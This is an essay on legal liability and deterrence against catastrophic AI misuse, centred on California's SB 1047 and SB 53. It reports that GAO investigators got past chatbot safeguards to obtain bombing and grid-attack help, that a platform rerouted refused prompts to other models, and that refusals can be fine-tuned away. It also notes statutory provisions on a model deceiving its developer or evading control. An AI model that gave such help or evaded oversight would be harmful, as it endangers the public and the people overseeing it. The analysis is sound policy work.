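# Liability and deterrence against catastrophic misuse of AI

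## What liability and deterrence are meant to do

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Deterrence means discouraging people from an act by giving them reason to expect a bad result. Legislators and courts are now working out how to apply both to the misuse of artificial intelligence, meaning harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, as opposed to harm from the system's own error or conduct. The hardest cases are the catastrophic ones, in which one attack could kill thousands of people or shut down a power grid. The two parties closest to such an attack are the user, who gives the model its task, and the developer, the company that trained the model and decided how to release it.

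Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that users asked ChatGPT how to spread pathogens through the air and how to make a vaccine-resistant measles strain, and that it answered. Experts in biology and terrorism who reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers accurate and simple enough for someone with school biology to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the police. It is uncertain whether any of the users meant to build a weapon, because people familiar with the exchanges could not tell real attempts from tests of what the chatbot would do, according to another summary of the investigation, Mediafax's *WSJ* (2026).

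Suppose that one of these users was in earnest and went on to release a pathogen. Prosecutors, regulators and victims could then pursue quite a few people and bodies:

- The user, for murder or terrorism if the attack comes off, and for an attempt or a threat if it doesn't. A Florida man who wrote to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges that included written threats to kill, after OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.
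- An accomplice who knowingly helps, for instance by lending a laboratory.
- A supplier of materials or equipment, whose exposure depends largely on what it knew about the buyer.
- A deployer, meaning a firm that builds a product on someone else's model or resells access to it. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, described an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed the prompts that its model Claude refused to more permissive models.
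- The developer. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. British Columbia has sued the same company for not warning police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose account, the province alleges, OpenAI had identified eight months before the attack.
- A state sponsor. Anthropic traced one request that came through the intermediary platform, for help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible, to a military research institute, although the application presented the researchers as civilians.

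That last case also shows that a developer may know little about a user's purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic could not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. The same work can serve vaccine research.

### Civil and criminal, before and after

In a criminal case the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can ask for prison. In a civil case an injured person, or a government acting as plaintiff, sues for money or a court order, and in common-law countries usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The same events can lead to both kinds of case, against different parties. In North Carolina, prosecutors charged a woman with attempting to murder her husband, then dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. The husband sued OpenAI in California,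 alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him, as Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reported. Besides the lower standard of proof, his suit has a different defendant and depends on what a company owes to people whom its customers may hurt, so OpenAI could lose without having committed a crime.

Rules and liability also differ in timing. A legislature can require a developer to test a model, restrict access to it or report dangerous users, and a regulator can penalise a breach before anyone is hurt. Liability after harm prescribes no method and only determines who must answer for an injury once it has happened. Criminal law can apply at either stage, since a prosecutor can charge an attempt before anyone dies.

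Neither rules that apply before harm nor liability after it covered the measles conversations. According to Mediafax, no federal rule required OpenAI to report a user who asked how to harm people. As far as anyone has reported, nobody was injured, so nobody had a claim afterwards either. If the strain had existed and spread, OpenAI's failure to report the user might have led to a very large lawsuit.

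People also expect civil liability to both compensate victims and prevent harm. In an overview of accident law, the legal economist Steven Shavell described liability as an implicit insurer for victims that also imposes risk on potential injurers. Other policies can serve one aim without the other. A fine paid to the treasury may deter other companies without compensating the bereaved, and a public fund can compensate the bereaved at no expense to the company. If compensation were the only aim, ordinary insurance would often provide it more cheaply, since liability requires spending on lawyers, courts and litigants' time. Because of this expense, and because payment cannot bring back the dead, the case for suing developers over a mass-casualty attack has to rest heavily on prevention.

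### The expected sanction

The usual way to reason about prevention comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated crime as something that a society influences through a few choices: how much it spends on police and courts, which helps determine the chance of conviction, and then the size and the form of the punishment. In its simplest version the formula is

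expected sanction = chance of being held to account × size of the sanction

or p × S. An actor goes ahead when the gain from the act, G, is larger than p × S. A one-in-ten chance of a $50 million judgment weighs, for someone indifferent to risk, the same as a certain bill for $5 million.

Raising the probability of punishment (p) takes detectives, laboratories and trials, while raising the severity of the sanction (S) can take only an amendment to a statute. Legislators may therefore try to make up for rare convictions with very harsh penalties, but this stops working when S reaches a ceiling. A court cannot collect more than a company has, and a state cannot imprison a person for longer than a lifetime. The ceiling seldom matters for ordinary crimes, but it matters a great deal for an attack that kills thousands, because the harm can keep growing after the sanction has reached its maximum.

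A company that takes less care gains mostly by saving money and time. In an invented example, a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from one in a hundred to one in two hundred. The safeguard prevents $50 million of expected damage a year, so society would want the developer to buy it. If courts would make the developer pay for the damage in half of such attacks, the safeguard saves it $25 million a year in expected liability, and a profit-minded manager buys it. If courts would do so in only three attacks out of ten, the saving drops to $15 million and the manager doesn't buy it, although the danger to everyone else is the same. These incentives also depend on the company believing that courts would make it pay, and a board that has never seen a judgment of this kind may put the chance close to zero, whatever the law is.

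A fraudster is closer to Becker's original subject because he wants money and the freedom to spend it. If he expects to take $200,000 and puts his chance of conviction at one in twenty, only a sanction he values at more than $4 million, such as a long prison term, will deter him. If police raised his estimate to one in four, a sanction he values at just over $800,000 would be enough. A developer that detects and reports fraud can therefore do more to deter it than a legislature that doubles the maximum sentence.

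An attacker who expects to die does not expect a court to sentence him, so S is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty, whatever the probability. His gain isn't money either, and no fine offsets it. Such attackers exist in terrorism generally, and terrorists have started using generative AI. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved it. That count covers plots of any sort, and the formula still applies to some degree to a plotter who hopes to get away.

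Threats aimed at people who are ready to die are largely useless. But an attacker gains only if the attack works, so the formula should include the chance of success, s, and compare the expected gain, s × G, with the expected punishment, p × S. Even when the expected punishment is zero, lowering s reduces the expected gain.

### Punishment, denial and the company in between

Military strategists have long distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, describes punishment as inflicting pain on an attacker that exceeds the benefits of attacking, and denial as making the target "indigestible". Punishment threatens a penalty after the act, which affects p and S. Denial makes the act likely to fail, which affects s. A locked laboratory, a vaccinated population and a chatbot that won't help an attacker are all forms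 of denial.

Denial has an advantage over punishment that the word "deterrence" tends to hide. A safeguard that fails to discourage an attacker may still stop him, whereas a threat of punishment that fails to discourage him has achieved nothing by the time of the attack. Someone who counts even a failed attack as a kind of martyrdom will go ahead whatever the threatened punishment, but the defenders are still better off if his weapon doesn't work.

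Developer liability uses the threat of punishment against the developer to produce denial against the attacker. A developer can be found and sued, it has money and investors to lose, and its managers respond to expected costs. If the law makes it answer for foreseeable misuse, it has a reason to train the model to refuse, screen requests, check who its customers are and perhaps hold back a capability altogether. These safeguards can stop an attacker who does not fear the lawsuit or has never heard of it. Liability can also make it easier to punish attackers, since a company that monitors misuse can pass what it finds to the police. Tom's Hardware describes three conversations with Claude, a model made by Anthropic, that reached police between August and the end of September 2026. Two of them led to felony charges against the users.

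Each step in this can fail. The company may not expect to pay. It may spend the money on lawyers and paperwork. Or it may try in good faith and build a safeguard that doesn't hold. There is evidence of this last failure. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two platforms gave information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted somewhat, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past this each time with common techniques, in under 12 hours per platform.

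MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and no basis for comparing platforms. The investigators also filled out the plans with outside sources and their own experience. The information was not new, but the platforms produced plans in hours that might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Four successes out of four are still evidence that these safeguards had not reduced s to very little for a persistent user.

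GAO's Kevin Walsh said that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies" operating them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Liability still seems to have a purpose, because a developer that can't make a model refuse reliably can decide whom to give it to and what to leave out of it. Anthropic, for one, restricts a wide range of biology queries on its newer models, as CBS News noted. The stronger objection to liability is that these restrictions also shut out people working on vaccines, and a developer that pays for every misuse but gets no credit for the cures will restrict too much.

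Attackers can also get around one developer's safeguards by switching models. The platform that Singh described sent refused prompts on to other models, and after Anthropic banned its accounts, the operator returned under new identities. A threat of liability against one developer denies the attacker only that developer's model, so it lowers s by much only if the other models he can reach are also guarded or are worse at the task.

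### When liability after harm is enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for deciding whether a society should control a risk through liability or through safety rules: whether the injurer or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when the injurer knows the risk better than a regulator would, can pay for the harm, and can't easily avoid being identified and sued.

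Shavell was writing about accidents, and his analysis only partly fits deliberate attacks. Civil liability works poorly against a person who releases a pathogen because, although he knows what he is doing, he has little money and he hides. Societies therefore deal with him through criminal law. The developer looks much more like Shavell's injurer, a business whose activity creates a risk of harm that the business wants to avoid.

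The developer is fairly well informed about its own models because it has the test results, the usage records and the engineers. A government may know more about outside threats, such as which groups are looking for weapons or which pathogens worry the intelligence services. A public authority can also learn about the models, as GAO did without telling the companies. On balance, knowledge still favours liability, because a regulator's detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months will often be out of date.

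The case for liability is weakest on compensation, because the damage from a successful mass-casualty attack could exceed everything a developer owns. Damages beyond what a court could collect also deter nobody.

The chance of escaping suit is harder to judge. A large AI company is easy to find and serve with a lawsuit, but a plaintiff has to show that its model contributed to the harm. An attacker may have used several models, or one that runs on his own computer and leaves no record with anyone else. He may also delete his chats. The husband in the North Carolina case says that the note he found, in his wife's handwriting, included the instruction "clear all convos". Every attack that nobody traces to a model lowers p for the developer, and as the invented safeguard above shows, a small drop in p can make a worthwhile precaution cost the developer more than it saves.

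Liability costs less to administer than inspection because courts act only when something has gone wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. This saves money when a catastrophe may never happen, but the saving is small compared with the damage the catastrophe would do.

These considerations conflict, but Shavell leans towards rules for dangerous activities. In the working paper that preceded the article, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) held that heavily regulated activities, especially those with significant hazards to health or the environment, ought to be "directly constrained in important ways". He still saw a role for liability. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed that neither instrument alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators lack perfect information and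 injurers have weaker incentives when they might not be sued or be able to pay. Using both is generally better. Rules can set a minimum that holds even for a company that expects never to pay damages, and liability gives a company that knows more than its regulator a reason to exceed that minimum. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that introduced the category of "critical harm", was an attempt to apply this combination to AI developers.

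## California's SB 1047 and the idea of critical harm

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe, and to pay if they neglected them. The California Assembly passed the final version 49 to 15 on 28 August 2024 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Its text is still useful because the drafters had to define when a company should be held responsible for a mass killing that one of its users commits. The version that both houses passed is the enrolled text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

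### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described such models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on more data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency was to update the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation. The agency could therefore never have extended the bill to a model that cost $60 million to train, however dangerous it was. Falling cloud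 prices would also have reduced the number of models covered. If a training run cost $120 million one year and an identical run cost $90 million two years later, only the first would have produced a covered model.

The bill also applied to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The clause on fine-tuned copies covered those tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the clause excludes a copy fine-tuned for $50,000. This looks like a drafting error, since the bill elsewhere required developers to test for this kind of tampering.

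### What counted as critical harm

A critical harm was any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
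- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The third item mostly concerns a system's own conduct, although a user could also cause such harm by giving a model a criminal goal and leaving it to work. The bill does not define "mass casualties." The $500 million alternative does not apply to weapons, so if a radiological device made a city centre unusable but killed nobody, the attorney general would have had to rely on the last item. A plot that police stopped in time did not count as a critical harm.

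The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin gave the view of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill. He wrote that information only people with highly specialised skills could find would not count as public, so the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers into a bioweapon would be a critical harm.

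The exclusion is harder to apply to cases like the GAO tests, where chatbots turned existing information into plans. A developer would have argued that every fact in such a plan was public, and the attorney general would have answered that the plan was not public and that a person without training could not have put it together. Calvin's example favours the attorney general's argument, but no court ruled on the question. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not have protected a developer whose model carried out a cyberattack itself.

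### What "materially enable" does when a user commits the crime

In ordinary injury law, a defendant can argue that it isn't responsible for an injury because someone else's crime came between its conduct and the injury, and courts sometimes agree. Under SB 1047, a harm could count as critical if a model materially enabled a user to cause it, so the user's guilt alone did not take the harm outside the bill.

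The bill does not define "materially enable". Its supporters, in *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, expected judges to ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without it. In Calvin's example, a criminal modifies a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because its model had not helped.

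The but-for test works badly when several developers sell models of similar ability. If an attacker could have used another model, the developer of the one they used can argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The developer can't make this argument under the bill's exception for public information, because information available only from a rival's covered model does not count as public. But it can still make the argument under the supporters' reading of "materially enable".

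The clause on penalties has a second weakness. It applies to a violation that "causes" death, injury or damage to property, but omits the words "materially enables". A developer's lawyers would surely have used this omission to argue that the user had caused the deaths. The attorney general could have replied that the clause also covers a violation that creates an imminent threat to public safety, or that the whole chapter concerns harm that other people carry out. The second reply seems to fit the definition better, but a judge would have had to decide.

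### The developer's duties

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced intruders, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modification of the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer chose what went into the protocol, but had to follow it, review it every year and publish a redacted copy.

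The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a careful company would take in its place, to implement safeguards and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model. The traceability duty, which got little attention, would have raised the chance of being held to account, the p in Becker's formula.

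The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a covered model or using it commercially if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban applied even if the developer had a well-written safety protocol. The bill allowed some risk but did not specify how far a model's benefits could justify it.

Shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can run the model on their own machines. According to the supporters' summary, a developer had no duty to shut down copies that other people controlled.

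From January 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident such as the theft of the weights. Firms that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to record who their customers were. That rule was aimed at people building models and would have identified hardly any of the people misusing them.

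### Who could enforce it, and when

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules. The bill gave victims no right to sue, though it left their rights under other laws intact. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting dangers could ask a court for an order protecting them.

Under SB 1047, if a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $150 million of computing, the maximum would be $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for a later one. Because the maximum depends on training cost, it would not rise with the number of deaths.

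The attorney general could also recover monetary damages, which the bill did not cap, along with punitive damages and legal fees. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of rivals with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a good protocol helped a developer but did not make it immune from liability.

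Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could have asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A developer that skipped its audit while its model posed no threat to anyone would have faced no fine and perhaps no injunction.

### From prevention towards deterrence

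Wiener's earlier drafts gave the state a much larger role before any harm occurred. According to LegiPlex, an early version required a developer to be able to shut down its model until the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", which depended on ruling out hazardous capabilities with a margin for safety. Plural Policy describes a later version that required companies to certify their compliance to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

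In a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it could not support the bill as it stood. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue for large penalties before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that applying its own safety policy to its first product launch had exposed many ambiguities. It proposed that the state require developers to publish safety protocols and be honest about them, but not dictate their contents. Under this proposal, a developer whose poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability, even if someone else had also helped cause it.

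Anthropic defended that last step by comparing AI developers to laptop makers. Courts would rightly refuse to blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker had no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This is a good argument for models that a company runs on its own servers. It is weaker once the company has published the weights and anyone can train the refusals away, although the company still chose to publish the weights.

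Wiener accepted much of this in the amendments of 15 August. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provision, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers now had to take reasonable care against catastrophe instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and the quality of their protocols became a factor in judging that care. He refused Anthropic's requests for 15 days to report incidents, no customer checks by cloud providers, and no catch-all in the definition of critical harm. He even brought the audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

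In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill halfway between the original and its own proposal. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred.

Anthropic was one of the companies that the bill would have regulated, and most of its requests would have lightened its own obligations. Its case against letting the state prescribe precautions is still sound, given Shavell's point about who knows the risk best. But limiting the state's role, as the August amendments did, made penalties a much weaker incentive. If a developer neglects its safeguards and the chance of an attack in a given year is one in a hundred, a $15 million penalty that depends on the attack happening costs the developer an average of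 $150,000 a year, even if the attorney general always wins. After the amendments, the incentive had to come almost entirely from damages.

Anthropic also suggested that honest sceptics might like the new approach, since they could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", though most of the peril would fall on other people. A company that wrongly puts the chance of an attack at one in a million will hardly respond to liability, but an audit or an injunction might have reached it in time.

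### A worked example

Suppose the bill had become law and a developer spent $150 million on computing to train a covered model, then published the weights. Someone else spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and posts it online. A user who has failed to get past the original model's safeguards downloads this copy and uses it to help make a pathogen that kills 2,000 people.

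A user who kills people with an AI model's help is liable for murder, and probably terrorism, under criminal laws that predate SB 1047. The bill put no duties on users, so it would not have increased the user's punishment.

The fine-tuner spent far less than $10 million, so under the bill he is not a developer and has no duties. Relatives of the dead could still sue him for negligence, and prosecutors could charge him as an accomplice if he knew of the plan.

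The developer is liable only if it broke one of its duties, which the attorney general would have to prove. The deaths qualify as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would probably cite the odd clause on fine-tuned copies to argue that the model used in the attack was not a derivative. The attorney general's best reply is that the original covered model materially enabled the attack, because $50,000 of fine-tuning could not have produced this ability on its own. The developer might also argue that the advice was public, or that its model did not add to what the user could do.

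If the attorney general gets past these points, the case depends on what the developer did before release. The bill required it to test for modifications by others. If its tests had shown that anyone could cheaply remove the model's refusals and then get expert help with pathogens, publishing the weights would look like an unreasonable risk. A developer that had tested carefully, removed the dangerous knowledge and matched its rivals' precautions might owe nothing, even if the same number of people had died.

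The civil penalty for a first violation would have been at most $15 million. A court might have treated the poor testing and the release as separate violations, with a maximum of $45 million for the second, but the text leaves this open. Damages had no cap, and at an illustrative $10 million per death they would have come to $20 billion, more than a thousand times the penalty, before any punitive damages. In practice, damages would have been limited by what the developer could pay, although a court could also have made affiliated companies pay if the group had been structured to avoid liability. A licence that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to the people who downloaded the model would have been void.

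SB 1047 would have sent penalties to a state enforcement fund, but it had no rule for distributing damages. Although the supporters' summary described the damages as redress for the harm, families who wanted to be sure of compensation would still have had to file their own lawsuits under ordinary law.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the bill feared that it would make publishing model weights too risky, since a developer might be liable for harmful changes that others made, as Maginative reported. Calvin answered that people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations, and that no agency could lower that figure. This threshold and the limit on shutdown protect hobbyists, universities and small firms, but they do little for a company that publishes a covered model itself. If tampering is cheap and the model can give dangerous help, reasonable care may well mean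 keeping the weights private. The critics were therefore right that the bill could stop some open releases. Whether that was a fault depends on how valuable those releases are and how much danger one accepts for them.

Critics also complained that the standards were vague. OpenAI said that the bill created an uncertain legal environment and that the federal government should regulate AI instead, according to ThePrint. Wiener replied, in a press release that Longterm Wiki preserves, that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. His supporters added that "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" are among the most common standards in law. They are, but drivers know roughly what reasonable care means because courts have decided many cases about driving, and no court had decided what it means for a model that could help to make a weapon. Some uncertainty was unavoidable because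 the bill left the details to the companies, as Anthropic wanted.

SB 1047 would have added requirements and enforcement that ordinary tort law lacks. Ordinary law doesn't require developers to publish a safety protocol or hire an auditor before anyone is hurt, and injured people have to bring their own cases against very rich companies. The bill would have given them something like a public prosecutor, with access to the company's unredacted records. The supporters' summary undersold the bill by accepting that developers already have to take reasonable care under tort law and claiming only that SB 1047 provided more clarity.

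Opposition came from well beyond the AI companies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener, before the August amendments, that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken American leadership in technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on 22 August, saying the bill's requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the amendments with adding flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill", an objection that amending the enforcement clauses could not resolve.

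### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) first objected to using size as a measure of danger. He wrote that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. This was his strongest point, and the bill's text supports it, since the $100 million floor meant the agency could never extend the rules to cheaper models. A defender could reply that missing some dangerous models is a reason to widen a law, and that the largest developers can best afford the precautions. The second reply follows Anthropic's view that the thresholds sensibly spared smaller companies.

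He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models. This objection fits accidents better than misuse. A hospital system that gives wrong doses is dangerous because of where it is used, but someone planning an attack can use a general chatbot at home, so the risk of misuse depends on what the model can help them do.

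Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he did not specify what evidence would be enough. This is a problem because the clearest evidence comes with the first catastrophe, and Anthropic had warned him that serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away.

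In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described as focusing on transparency.

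## The state laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described the vetoed bill as "a stricter version of the new law". New York and Illinois have since enacted laws similar to SB 53. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. None of them prohibits companies from releasing a dangerous model or raises the fine when people die.

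### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". In the statute's text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

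- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets its casualty threshold at 50, whereas SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined. An earlier version of SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, set the threshold at 100. SB 53's property damage threshold is twice SB 1047's.

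SB 53's definition leaves out some misuse that SB 1047 covered. SB 1047 included cyberattacks for which a model merely gave precise instructions, but SB 53 includes them only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A hacker who consults a chatbot at every step while shutting down a power grid is therefore not covered, however great the damage, though one who leaves the attack to an unsupervised autonomous system may be. SB 53 also has no catch-all for other harms of similar severity, so it does not cover help with a conventional bomb. GAO's investigators got help with both a bombing and a grid attack, and neither seems to count if a person carries out the plan.

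The exclusion for public information, however, favors the state more than SB 1047's did. It applies only if the information is available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer whose model assembled a weapon recipe from fifty obscure papers would struggle to qualify by pointing to those papers, and could not qualify by pointing to a rival's chatbot.

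### Who must do what

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the section on civil penalties names only the large ones.

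Newsom had objected to using size as a measure of danger, but the law he signed still uses it. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan for catastrophic risk. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which precautions it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's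 Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about any of this, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of an incident weakens this requirement. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report of the theft itself within 72 hours. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The measles conversations with ChatGPT would not have required a report either, since nobody had been hurt. The main exception is a model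 deceiving its developer to get around controls, which can count as an incident before anyone is injured.

### What SB 53 dropped

SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer can lawfully release a model that it has assessed as dangerous, as long as it reports the assessment honestly and its own framework permits the release. The developer writes that framework and can change it. A developer could loosen its rules, release the model the next day, and publish the new rules, with a justification, up to 30 days after the change.

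SB 53 also omits the compulsory shutdown ability and the customer checks by cloud providers. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature removed that requirement.

The civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A violation means failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow the company's own framework.

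For a $100 million training run, SB 1047 would have capped penalties at $10 million (10 percent) for a first violation and $30 million (30 percent) for later ones, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million. The gap widens as training costs rise. For a $1 billion run, SB 1047's first penalty could have reached $100 million, but SB 53's maximum would still be $1 million.

This comparison is a little unfair to SB 53, because SB 1047's penalty required that a violation cause harm or an imminent threat. At the one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of an attack assumed earlier, SB 1047's $10 million penalty costs a careless developer $100,000 a year on average. SB 53's fine can follow a breach that hurts nobody. A developer that commits one breach a year and has a one-in-ten chance of paying the full fine also expects to pay $100,000 a year. Neither sum matters much to a company with $500 million in revenue.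 SB 53's omission of the attorney general's power to recover damages, which SB 1047 left uncapped, is a more serious loss.

In the earlier example, a fine-tuned copy of a published model helped someone kill 2,000 people with a pathogen. Assuming the model gave expert-level help, the developer would have to report the deaths to the state. If the developer had published an adequate framework and followed it, it would owe the state nothing. If it had broken its framework, it would owe up to $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a $15 million penalty and damages that might run to billions.

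### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form much closer to SB 1047. According to PYMNTS, the bill barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. If another person's crime intervened, such as an attack by a user, the bill limited the developer's liability unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm.

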